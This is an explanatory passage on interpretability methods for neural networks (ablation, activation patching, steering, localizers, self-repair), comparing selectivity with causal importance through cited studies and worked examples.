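A researcher with access to a network can run the experiment that the neuroscientist in the pain example could only imagine, though whether it is the right experiment depends on what she wants to know. Sharkey and colleagues divide a component's function into what activates the component and what its activity causes. They recommend describing both, because components can share one and differ in the other. A thermometer and a thermostat both respond to the temperature of a room, but only the thermostat turns on the heating. Someone who recorded only their responses to temperature could not tell them apart.

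In a sparse autoencoder, one set of weights determines how strongly a feature activates, and another, the direction d, determines what the feature adds to the rebuilt activations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats these as separate operations, reading and writing, and a feature can be easy to interpret in one but not the other.

### Changing the input

The inputs that activate a component most, called its max-activating examples, are only correlational evidence of what makes it active, because texts that share a topic also share vocabulary, tone and other features. A researcher can find out which of these features matters by changing one and keeping the rest fixed.

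Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one direction, or "emotion vector", per emotion. The texts that most strongly activated each vector fit its name. They then tested the vectors on sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varying only the dose, from safe to dangerous, and the activations changed with the dose. This sentence alone could not rule out that a vector responds to large numbers in general, but they also varied the scenario.

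A test that randomizes the stimulus is causal even though it leaves the component alone. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) explains why, using a standard definition of cause. X is a cause of Y if the distribution P(Y | do(X = x)) depends on x, where "do" means that someone sets X to x from outside. If an experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, brain activity cannot have caused the stimulus, and no hidden factor can have caused both. Any activity that varies with the stimulus must therefore be an effect of it, though perhaps an indirect one.

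The argument applies to brain imaging as much as to networks, so imaging could always test what causes a region to become active. To test what the activity itself causes, researchers have to set it themselves. In a network, they mainly do this through ablation, activation patching and steering.

### Ablation: does the network need the component?

To ablate a component, a researcher measures the network's accuracy on a set of prompts, then replaces the component's output with something uninformative and measures accuracy on the same prompts again. If accuracy falls, the network needed the component for those prompts.

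The procedure requires choosing a replacement value, because a network has no value that means "nothing here", as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. Researchers commonly use one of three replacements.

| Version | What replaces the component's output | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | A value with no special meaning to the network |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over many inputs | A typical value, identical for every input |
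| Resampled ablation | The component's output on a different input | A realistic value, but with information about the wrong input |

All three remove everything the component's output conveyed about the current input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) therefore calls them total ablations, in contrast to adding random noise, which removes only part of the information. But zero ablation can remove more than information. Suppose a neuron's output always lies between 4 and 6, and later layers work properly only when they receive a value near 5. Setting the output to 5 removes what the neuron conveys about the input. Setting it to 0 also removes a constant that the later layers depend on, so accuracy could fall even if the variation between 4 and 6 had no use.

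The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that when researchers removed the parts that a particular method had identified as important for a prediction, the three replacement methods agreed to within seven points. When researchers instead kept only those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros but only 3 percent with resampled values. A claim that part of a network is enough by itself can therefore depend heavily on what researchers substitute for the rest.

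Removing almost any large group of components does some damage, so a fall in accuracy needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the chosen group with a random group of the same size and the same mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the chosen group) ÷ accuracy of the intact network

For example, a network might get 90 percent of prompts right when intact, 85 percent with a random group removed, and 40 percent with the chosen group removed. The necessity is then (85 − 40) ÷ 90 = 0.5. Without the comparison with a random group, the researcher would attribute to the chosen group 5 percentage points of damage that removing any group of that size would have caused.

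### Activation patching: does the component carry the difference?

An ablation can disturb everything that a component does with a prompt. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, concerns a particular landmark and asks for a location, and a component might matter for any of these reasons. Activation patching allows the researcher to test one of them at a time. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the network:

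1. In the clean run, the network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. All later layers then compute as usual.

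If the network now answers "Paris", that one activation was enough to change the city. Usually the answer moves only part of the way, so researchers need a scale. A network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" gives one number per run, and the normalized effect is:

effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

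An effect of 1 means the copied activation fully restored the clean answer, and an effect of 0 means it changed nothing. For instance, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is (2.5 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logits to probabilities because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

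The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and the same words in Italian finds components that deal with the language. Neither experiment finds components that treat both of its prompts alike, however important they are. An effect of 0 therefore shows only that copying a component's activation did not transfer the difference between the two prompts, and the component may still matter.

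Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. This amounts to a resampled ablation with a carefully chosen replacement, and like other ablations it tests whether the component is necessary. The two directions often give different results.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between necessary and sufficient components with a made-up network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Restoring only the head's activation in that prompt has no effect, because the neuron receives "Nobel" but still not "Peace". Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back "Prize". In the original prompt, corrupting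 either the head or the neuron removes the correct answer. The head is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If two components could each produce the answer alone, restoring either would bring it back, and corrupting only one would not remove it.

### Steering: what does more of it do?

Ablation and patching use values of zero or values that the network produced itself. Steering adds something to the activations to see where the output goes. In its simplest form, the researcher takes the activations h at some layer and replaces them with

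h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. A common way to get v, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also uses, is to take pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, subtract the activations for one member of each pair from those for the other, and average the differences. Random vectors of the same length as v provide a control, since a large enough push in any direction may change the output.

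Ablating a direction d is the same as steering along it with a strength α that depends on the input. *Angular Steering* (2025) gives the formula for ablation as h − (d·h)d, where d has length 1 and d·h measures how far h extends along d. So α is −(d·h), which always cancels the component exactly. With a fixed α, a researcher can instead push the activations further along d than any ordinary input would.

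Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether their emotion vectors influence what Claude prefers. They had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active when an activity had a high rating (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector when it had a low one (−0.74). The researchers then added an emotion vector while the model processed the words for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points goes from winning half of its comparisons with an equal rival to winning about 77 percent. Across 35 vectors, a vector's original correlation with the ratings predicted how steering with it changed them (r = 0.85).

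A feature's effect can also be hard to guess from the inputs that activate it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 that activates on the word "primary". When they amplified it while the model continued the sentence "She saw a", moderate amplification had no clear effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature's activations correctly indicated what it detects, but they did not show that later layers would use it to predict "school". Amplifying a feature in a later layer led the model to write fluently about a girl's messy hair, although the hair-related words the feature promoted were not among the tokens that activated it most strongly.

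If adding a direction to a network's activations changes the output as intended, then later layers respond to that direction. The network may still not need it for ordinary work, because the researcher may have added far more of it than the network ever produces. Ablation, which removes the direction, is a more direct test of whether the network needs it.

### Two invented units

An invented example shows the difference between selectivity and effect. A network must supply the last word of 1,000 prompts, half of them in French, and gets 90 percent of the French prompts right. A researcher records two of its neurons, unit A and unit B, and then zero-ablates each in turn.

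| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| French prompts on which it fires | 475 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Other prompts on which it fires | 25 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Likelihood ratio for French | 19 | 1.5 |
| Probability of French when it fires, from a prior of 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on French prompts before ablation | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on French prompts after ablation | 90% | 55% |

Someone who looked only at activations would call A the French unit and ignore B. A might even pass a causal test of what activates it. If A stops firing when French prompts are translated into English, then French text causes A to fire. But if nothing downstream uses A's output, ablating A cannot change any answer, patching A from a French run into an English run would have an effect of 0, and steering along it would do nothing at any strength.

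Ablating B reduces the number of correct answers in French from 450 to 275. If B's output is zero whenever it does not fire, zero ablation changes nothing on the 200 French prompts where B does not fire. All 175 lost answers must then come from the 300 French prompts where it fires, so the network depends on B for more than half of those prompts. Mean ablation would not allow this calculation, because it would also change B's output on the other 200.

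B matters a lot for French even though it also fires on 200 other prompts. One possible explanation is that later layers use B only in combination with another signal present in French text, as the neuron in the Nobel example needs both words. B's activity on the other prompts would then have no effect. The researcher can check this by ablating B and measuring accuracy on those prompts too. If accuracy stays the same, she has evidence that B contributes to French in particular. If it also falls by 35 points, B probably does something that the network needs in any language.

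Li and Subramani extracted groups of attention heads and other large blocks that were important for six tasks. The groups were often necessary for their tasks but not specific to them. With one of the two search methods, ablating a task's own group reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' groups. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

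In Weiskopf's terms, A supports predictive reverse inference about French but not functional reverse inference. It is a marker, like hemoglobin A1C in diabetes. B supports functional but not predictive reverse inference, provided that ablating it doesn't harm performance on the other prompts. There is then good evidence that processing French is part of B's function, but seeing B fire on a new prompt raises the probability of French only from 0.5 to 0.6. Strictly, functional reverse inference also requires the component's activity to be a good indicator, and ablating B can't make its activity a better one. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show which operation B performs. Hu and colleagues describe this gap as the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

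Which unit is more useful depends on the purpose. A is better for sorting incoming text by language, even though the network doesn't use it. Someone who wants to shrink the network without harming its French could delete A but should keep B.

Units like A are possible because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers receive. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) explain in *Encoded Early, Used Late* that information added by an early layer can stay readable even if no later layer uses it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both patterns in a single network that counts objects in images. Near the output, a probe could read the total number of objects from the activations for individual objects, although patching those activations changed nothing. In the middle layers, a probe did much worse,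 but patching could change the network's count.

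## Are the components that respond most to a task the ones it needs?

Units A and B in the French example are hypothetical. If selective components in real networks are usually also important, researchers could infer what a task needs from what responds to it and would rarely need ablation. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether they are by removing components chosen for their activity and comparing the damage with that from removing other components.

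### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied networks that classify images. One kind recognized handwritten digits, another sorted small photographs into the ten classes of a dataset called CIFAR-10, and a third worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection. For each unit, the researchers found the class of image with the highest average activity, m₁, and the average activity over all other classes, m₂. They then calculated an index of class selectivity:

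selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's error on new images rose.

A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. In the digit networks, the rank correlation was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. On ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying a network through its most selective units, or through the inputs that excite a unit most, may mislead researchers.

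Their index is a narrow measure of selectivity. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A unit that responded equally to all six animals and never to a vehicle would detect animals perfectly, but its index would be only 0.29, because five of the nine other classes also activate it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for features that several classes share. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes.

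How important a unit seems also depends on how the damage from removing it is measured. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it often seriously damages accuracy on a few of them. Removing a unit selective for beds, for example, greatly reduced accuracy on the classes in which beds matter. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on just one of 365 equally common classes, average accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. Judged by the average, a unit whose removal lowers accuracy by one point on every class would look seven times as important.

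Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and measured how well it could still tell each kind from all the others. Guessing would get 50 percent right. For ski resorts, the intact network scored 81.4 percent. Removing the four units that mattered most for ski resorts, out of 512 in one late layer, lowered the score to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent. Accuracy across all scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

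Bau and colleagues chose these units for the damage their removal caused, and only afterwards looked at what activated them. The experiment therefore shows that the units a class depends on can have a recognizable meaning, but reverse inference needs the converse, that a network depends on the units with a recognizable meaning. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) casts doubt on this. It gives the average loss in class performance from removing units as around 8 percent, with 50 percent in one extreme case, and predicts that a network could lose all 37 of its "airplane" units and still detect airplanes almost as well.

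Bau and colleagues tested the converse in another network, which generates pictures of churches. They ranked units by how closely the areas where each was active matched the areas where trees appeared in the finished picture. Removing the 20 best-matching units reduced tree pixels by 53.3 percent over 10,000 pictures and left buildings unchanged. The network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. When the researchers forced 20 "door" units to be active, doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never on trees or in the sky.

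A match between a unit's activity and trees in the picture is better evidence of the unit's function in a generator than in a classifier. In a generator, the unit is active before the picture contains a tree, so it can't be responding to the tree. Either it helps to produce the tree, or its activity has a common cause with something that does.

These experiments do not show whether networks have to learn selective units at all. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' findings, since one network may depend on selective units even if another could work without them.

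Selectivity has been a better guide to which units a task needs when researchers removed whole groups of units. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that had learned from natural images without labels. Some units had become selective for faces, others for bodies, scenes or words, and removing each group impaired recognition in a distinct way.

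Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched 35 trained networks for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes, using pictures that neuroscientists use to find selective regions in the human brain. They reliably found selective units, but found very different ones when they used a different set of pictures. Removing the selective units had little effect on how well the rest of the network's activity predicted brain scans of people looking at the same images. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. However, the study tested only how removing units affected the prediction of brain activity, and a unit could be useless for that and still matter for recognizing faces.

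### Information that a network holds but does not use

Information about a property, such as whether a word is a noun, is often spread over many units, so a probe may be able to read the property from a layer even if no single unit is selective for it. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a network uses what a probe can read. A linear probe reads the property along some direction in activation space. The researcher ablates that direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the property. She then runs the rest of the network on the edited activations. If its predictions hardly change, the network was not using the property, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

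Hu and colleagues cite this work for finding that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the network's behavior. They also cite Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. In a more recent case, Huang and Chang could read the total from activations in the object-counting network, even though those activations had no effect on its answer. Such cases are not surprising, since ordinary training does not penalize a network for keeping harmless information.

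Hu and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read information about a task from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. A search for selective units can therefore miss much of the information available to the rest of the system.

### Localizers from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the language regions in an individual's brain with a test called a localizer. They scan the person reading sentences and then lists of invented words, and select the places that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this test to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the activations at the output of every layer. They ranked the units by t-value, the difference between a unit's average activations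 on the sentences and on the non-words, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units, so the top 1 percent contains about 1,300.

In ten models, the researchers set the top-ranked units to zero and compared the effect with that of removing three random sets of the same size. Removing the top-ranked 0.125 percent of units reduced scores on three language benchmarks by a standardized effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the random sets. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool" after losing its top 1 percent of units, but still wrote that the fox "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1 percent.

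This is good evidence that the selected units matter more than typical units. It is weaker evidence that they matter for language in particular, because a model that can only write "fool" would fail at almost anything that involves writing. But within one benchmark, performance fell far more on judging whether sentences are acceptable and whether they express a positive sentiment than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences from text.

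*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified "key" neurons for different parts of speech in Llama 3. Removing the key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3 and 4.9 percent.

Localizers have worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested both abilities in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The theory-of-mind localizer compares ten stories in which somebody has a false belief with ten in which a photograph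 no longer matches the scene. Both kinds of story involve an outdated record of the world, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about what someone thinks. The localizer for demanding reasoning compares hard arithmetic problems with easy ones.

The researchers removed the top 1 percent of units, the bottom 1 percent, or a random 1 percent, with 15 random draws per model, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. Removing the top units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did. On MATH, a set of math problems, removing the bottom units lowered scores significantly more than removing the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units chosen with the arithmetic localizer lowered scores more than removing those chosen with the theory-of-mind localizer.

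Ten stories of each kind may be too few to find the right units. Suppose the researchers rank units by t-value, and a relevant unit's average activity differs between the two kinds of story by half a standard deviation. Its expected t-value is about 5.5 with 240 stories of each kind, but about 1.1 with ten. With ten, chance alone gives 1 percent of irrelevant units a t-value above 2.55. In a model with 131,072 units, that is about 1,300 irrelevant units, enough to fill the top 1 percent. Most of the relevant units would be left out, and the "theory-of-mind units" would be little better than a random sample. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader sets of stimuli, and mention one with 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions without the pain.

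The arithmetic localizer has a different weakness, because comparing hard with easy sums cancels out whatever both require. A unit that the model needs for every sum responds about equally in both conditions, so it will not rank near the top. The localizer also used only addition and subtraction, whereas the benchmarks include algebra and geometry. This could explain why the top units were not especially important, but it doesn't fully explain why removing the bottom units did more harm than removing random ones.

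### One attention pattern in three models

Researchers often infer an attention head's function from which tokens it takes information from, which is a more specific sign than how active the head is. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how well this sign carries over from one model to another. The main task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". A well-known study of the small model GPT-2 had found "name-mover" heads, which, at the end of the sentence, attend to the recipient's name and help copy it into the answer.

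Xu looked for heads with the same pattern in three larger models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all of their roughly one billion weights on every token, while OLMoE has seven billion and uses about one billion at a time. Xu measured how selective each head was at the final position:

name-mover selectivity = attention to the recipient's name ÷ attention to the giver's name

The giver's name occurs twice, and the formula uses whichever mention receives more attention. In each model, Xu replaced the outputs of the five most selective heads with their averages. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, and the ± figures are standard deviations across the ten random sets.

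| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of the most selective head | 19.9 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Change after removing five name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Change after removing five random heads | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

Only OLMoE's result differed clearly from its control, with accuracy more than three standard deviations below the average for random heads. OLMo lost almost as much accuracy, but its result was within one standard deviation of the average for random heads. Pythia's accuracy rose by about one standard deviation more than it did with random heads, so its name-mover heads were at best unnecessary on their own, even though Pythia had by far the most selective head of the three models.

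Xu also expresses the OLMoE effect as 34 times the control. That ratio is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If the ten random sets had caused an average drop of 2 points instead of 0.5, which could easily have happened by chance, the ratio would have been 9.

All three models rank the recipient's name above the giver's on more than 99 percent of prompts, but they seem to depend on different heads. Removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the giver's name. Removing five of these lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 6.6 ± 9.3 for random heads.

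Pythia's name-mover heads may still contribute to the task. Removing the five heads that attend to the giver's name lowered Pythia's accuracy by 33 points, and removing the name-mover heads as well increased the drop to 53. Redundancy could explain why removing the name-mover heads alone caused no such drop. Accuracy can also be too coarse a measure. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the giver's name left accuracy almost unchanged but shrank the average gap between the two names' logits from 3.95 to 0.95.

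Xu repeated the exercise on three other tasks, each time selecting heads whose attention fit the task, and the results varied just as much. In one task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the starting year lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, OLMo's by 1 point and OLMoE's by 5 points, while removing random heads barely lowered any model's score. In another task, the models had to recall which of two people lived in which city. Removing the five selected heads raised Pythia's accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Four of these heads attended mainly to the first token of the text and secondarily to the city.

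Twelve combinations of task and model are a small sample, and each model comes from a single training run. A Pythia model trained from a different random start might rely on different heads. Xu's control is also weak when the selected heads are in the first layer, because removing almost any five heads there does severe damage. On a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing random heads lowered OLMo's score by an average of 57.5 points, so removing the selected heads could not lower it much further.

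### What a difference in activity leaves out

A component's effect on a task depends on how much its activity changes and on how much the output responds to that change. Localizers measure only the change in activity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that combines both quantities. They used pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each neuron they calculated:

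estimated effect = difference in activation between the prompts × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference between the two answers changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 4 between the prompts and its gradient is 0.01, while another's differs by 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The first neuron's estimated effect is 0.04 and the second's is 0.5, so ranking by activity puts the neuron with the smaller estimated effect on top.

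Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from the alternative prompt and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

| Neurons selected for | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
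| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9 percent within a domain and 2.5 percent across domains. The effect was smallest for social reasoning, but it was still about four times as large on social tasks as on others. This makes it less likely that Jamaa and colleagues failed to find theory-of-mind units because language models have none. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they don't cleanly compare the selection methods. A clean comparison would require ranking the same neurons in the same model with both methods.

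These experiments do not give a general rate at which selectivity predicts importance, because each group chose its own tasks, cutoffs and measures of damage. They do give some idea of when the prediction is likely to hold. Selectivity predicted importance for language in all ten models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, with a broad contrast and hundreds of examples. It also predicted importance in the church generator, where Bau and colleagues compared activity with the network's output rather than its input. It was a poor predictor when researchers averaged the damage over many classes or used a subtle contrast with few examples, and an inconsistent one when Xu looked in other models for a pattern known from one model.

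In terms of the formula, ranking components by activity works if their gradients are similar, or if the components with the largest differences in activation also tend to have the largest gradients. A researcher can't tell from recorded activity alone whether either condition holds, but if she has access to the network, she can check with attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all neurons at once.

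## When does an intervention mislead about function?

The interpretability company Goodfire recently published a striking ablation. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After researchers removed 18 neurons that they had linked to the film, it answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a genuine causal experiment with a suitable control, but points out that it shows only that the group matters. Saying what the neurons do takes a further step, which usually runs as follows:

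1. If a component does X, removing it will change the behavior.
2. Removing the component changed the behavior.
3. So the component does X.

This is the inference Poldrack criticized, with an ablation in place of an activation, and it is invalid for the same reason. Neuroscientists make the same mistake with lesions. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, recalls reviewing a paper whose hypothesis assumed that a certain neuron controls a certain function. He found that the studies it cited showed only that disrupting the neuron affects the function. Bernard thinks such inferences often turn out to be right, and he still wants researchers to perturb brains, but he wants them to ask first whether the result has other interpretations. Ablation results in neural networks often have other interpretations.

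### Later components can make up for the loss

The best-studied case is the task with Mary and John, for which GPT-2 small has three main name-mover heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's logit normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

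Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It makes ablation underestimate the importance of the main heads, because the backups compensate for their loss, and of the backups, because they contribute little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in activation, gradient and ablation effect as long as the rest of the network is intact.

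Their remedy is to ablate each candidate head u twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads:

score(u) = size of u's effect with the main heads removed − size of u's effect with them in place

This score ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary single ablations. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score no longer picked out the backups. The backups therefore respond to what the network has lost, not just to the amount of disruption. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports the same for a vision model. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

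It is less clear how compensation works. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair systematically in 2024 and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their view, some later components constantly counteract the main component, and ablating it merely stops them from doing so. For example, suppose one component adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, other components add 4, and a later component subtracts 2 in response to the first. Ablating the first component also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls from 7 to 4. The measured effect is 3, although the component was contributing 5.

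To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons on a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

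contribution of r = own + γ × λ

Of the 81 components the researchers tested, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and the fitted lines predicted intermediate values fairly well. A component that switched on only when the main signal failed would instead stay flat until some point and then rise. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, which makes those 52 counterweights. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions do not apply to the models as a whole.

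Counterweights may not explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from the model Pythia-410M one after another. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, as counterweights would, while the backup heads responded more strongly. The experimenters then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. This still reduced the suppression, but the backup heads hardly responded. The signal that activates them must therefore travel at least partly by another route.

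### Several components can carry the same signal

Removing a component can also have little effect because other components were already doing the same job, as may have happened with Pythia's name-mover heads. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives a clearer example from a small language model built so that some units compute explicit logical combinations such as "A and not B". One readable unit distinguishes function words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, from content words. Ablating its output had a negligible effect on the model's loss, less than 0.001 nats.

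Oskin then removed the direction for this distinction from the whole layer's output, which deletes the signal from every unit that carries it. That did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length, and the damage was greater at function words. For another unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. These ratios may exaggerate the features' importance, because removing one random direction from a large space usually does very little. But they show that the network uses information that the single ablations had missed.

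Oskin concludes that a unit's firing can be good evidence that the network is using a feature, even if the network doesn't need that unit. This complicates the earlier example of unit A, which fired on French text and could be ablated without harm. Nothing downstream used A's output, but a researcher who saw only the ablation result could not rule out that a dozen other units carried the same signal. She would have to remove the French direction from all of them at once to find out.

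### The replacement value can do the damage

Ablation can also make a component look more informative than it is. In one experiment, Yavuz asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction also carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin did not change.

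The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical variation of about 0.12. Later layers evidently depended on this constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried any information about Paris or Stockholm. The standard control, a random group of neurons, could not reveal this because random neurons neither carry the answer nor supply an important constant.

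With a component that does carry relevant information, zero ablation can have opposite effects on different prompts. Let a be a neuron's value on the current statement, a′ its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and v the replacement. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use:

λ = (a + a′ − 2v) ÷ (a′ − a)

Suppose the neuron has a value of 2 on true statements and 6 on false ones. Setting it to 0 gives λ = 8 ÷ 4 = 2 on a true statement, which doubles the normal signal. On a false statement it gives λ = 8 ÷ (−4) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. Replacing the value with the average, 4, gives λ = 0 on both kinds of statement. Averaging the effect of zero ablation over all statements would therefore mix amplification with reversal.

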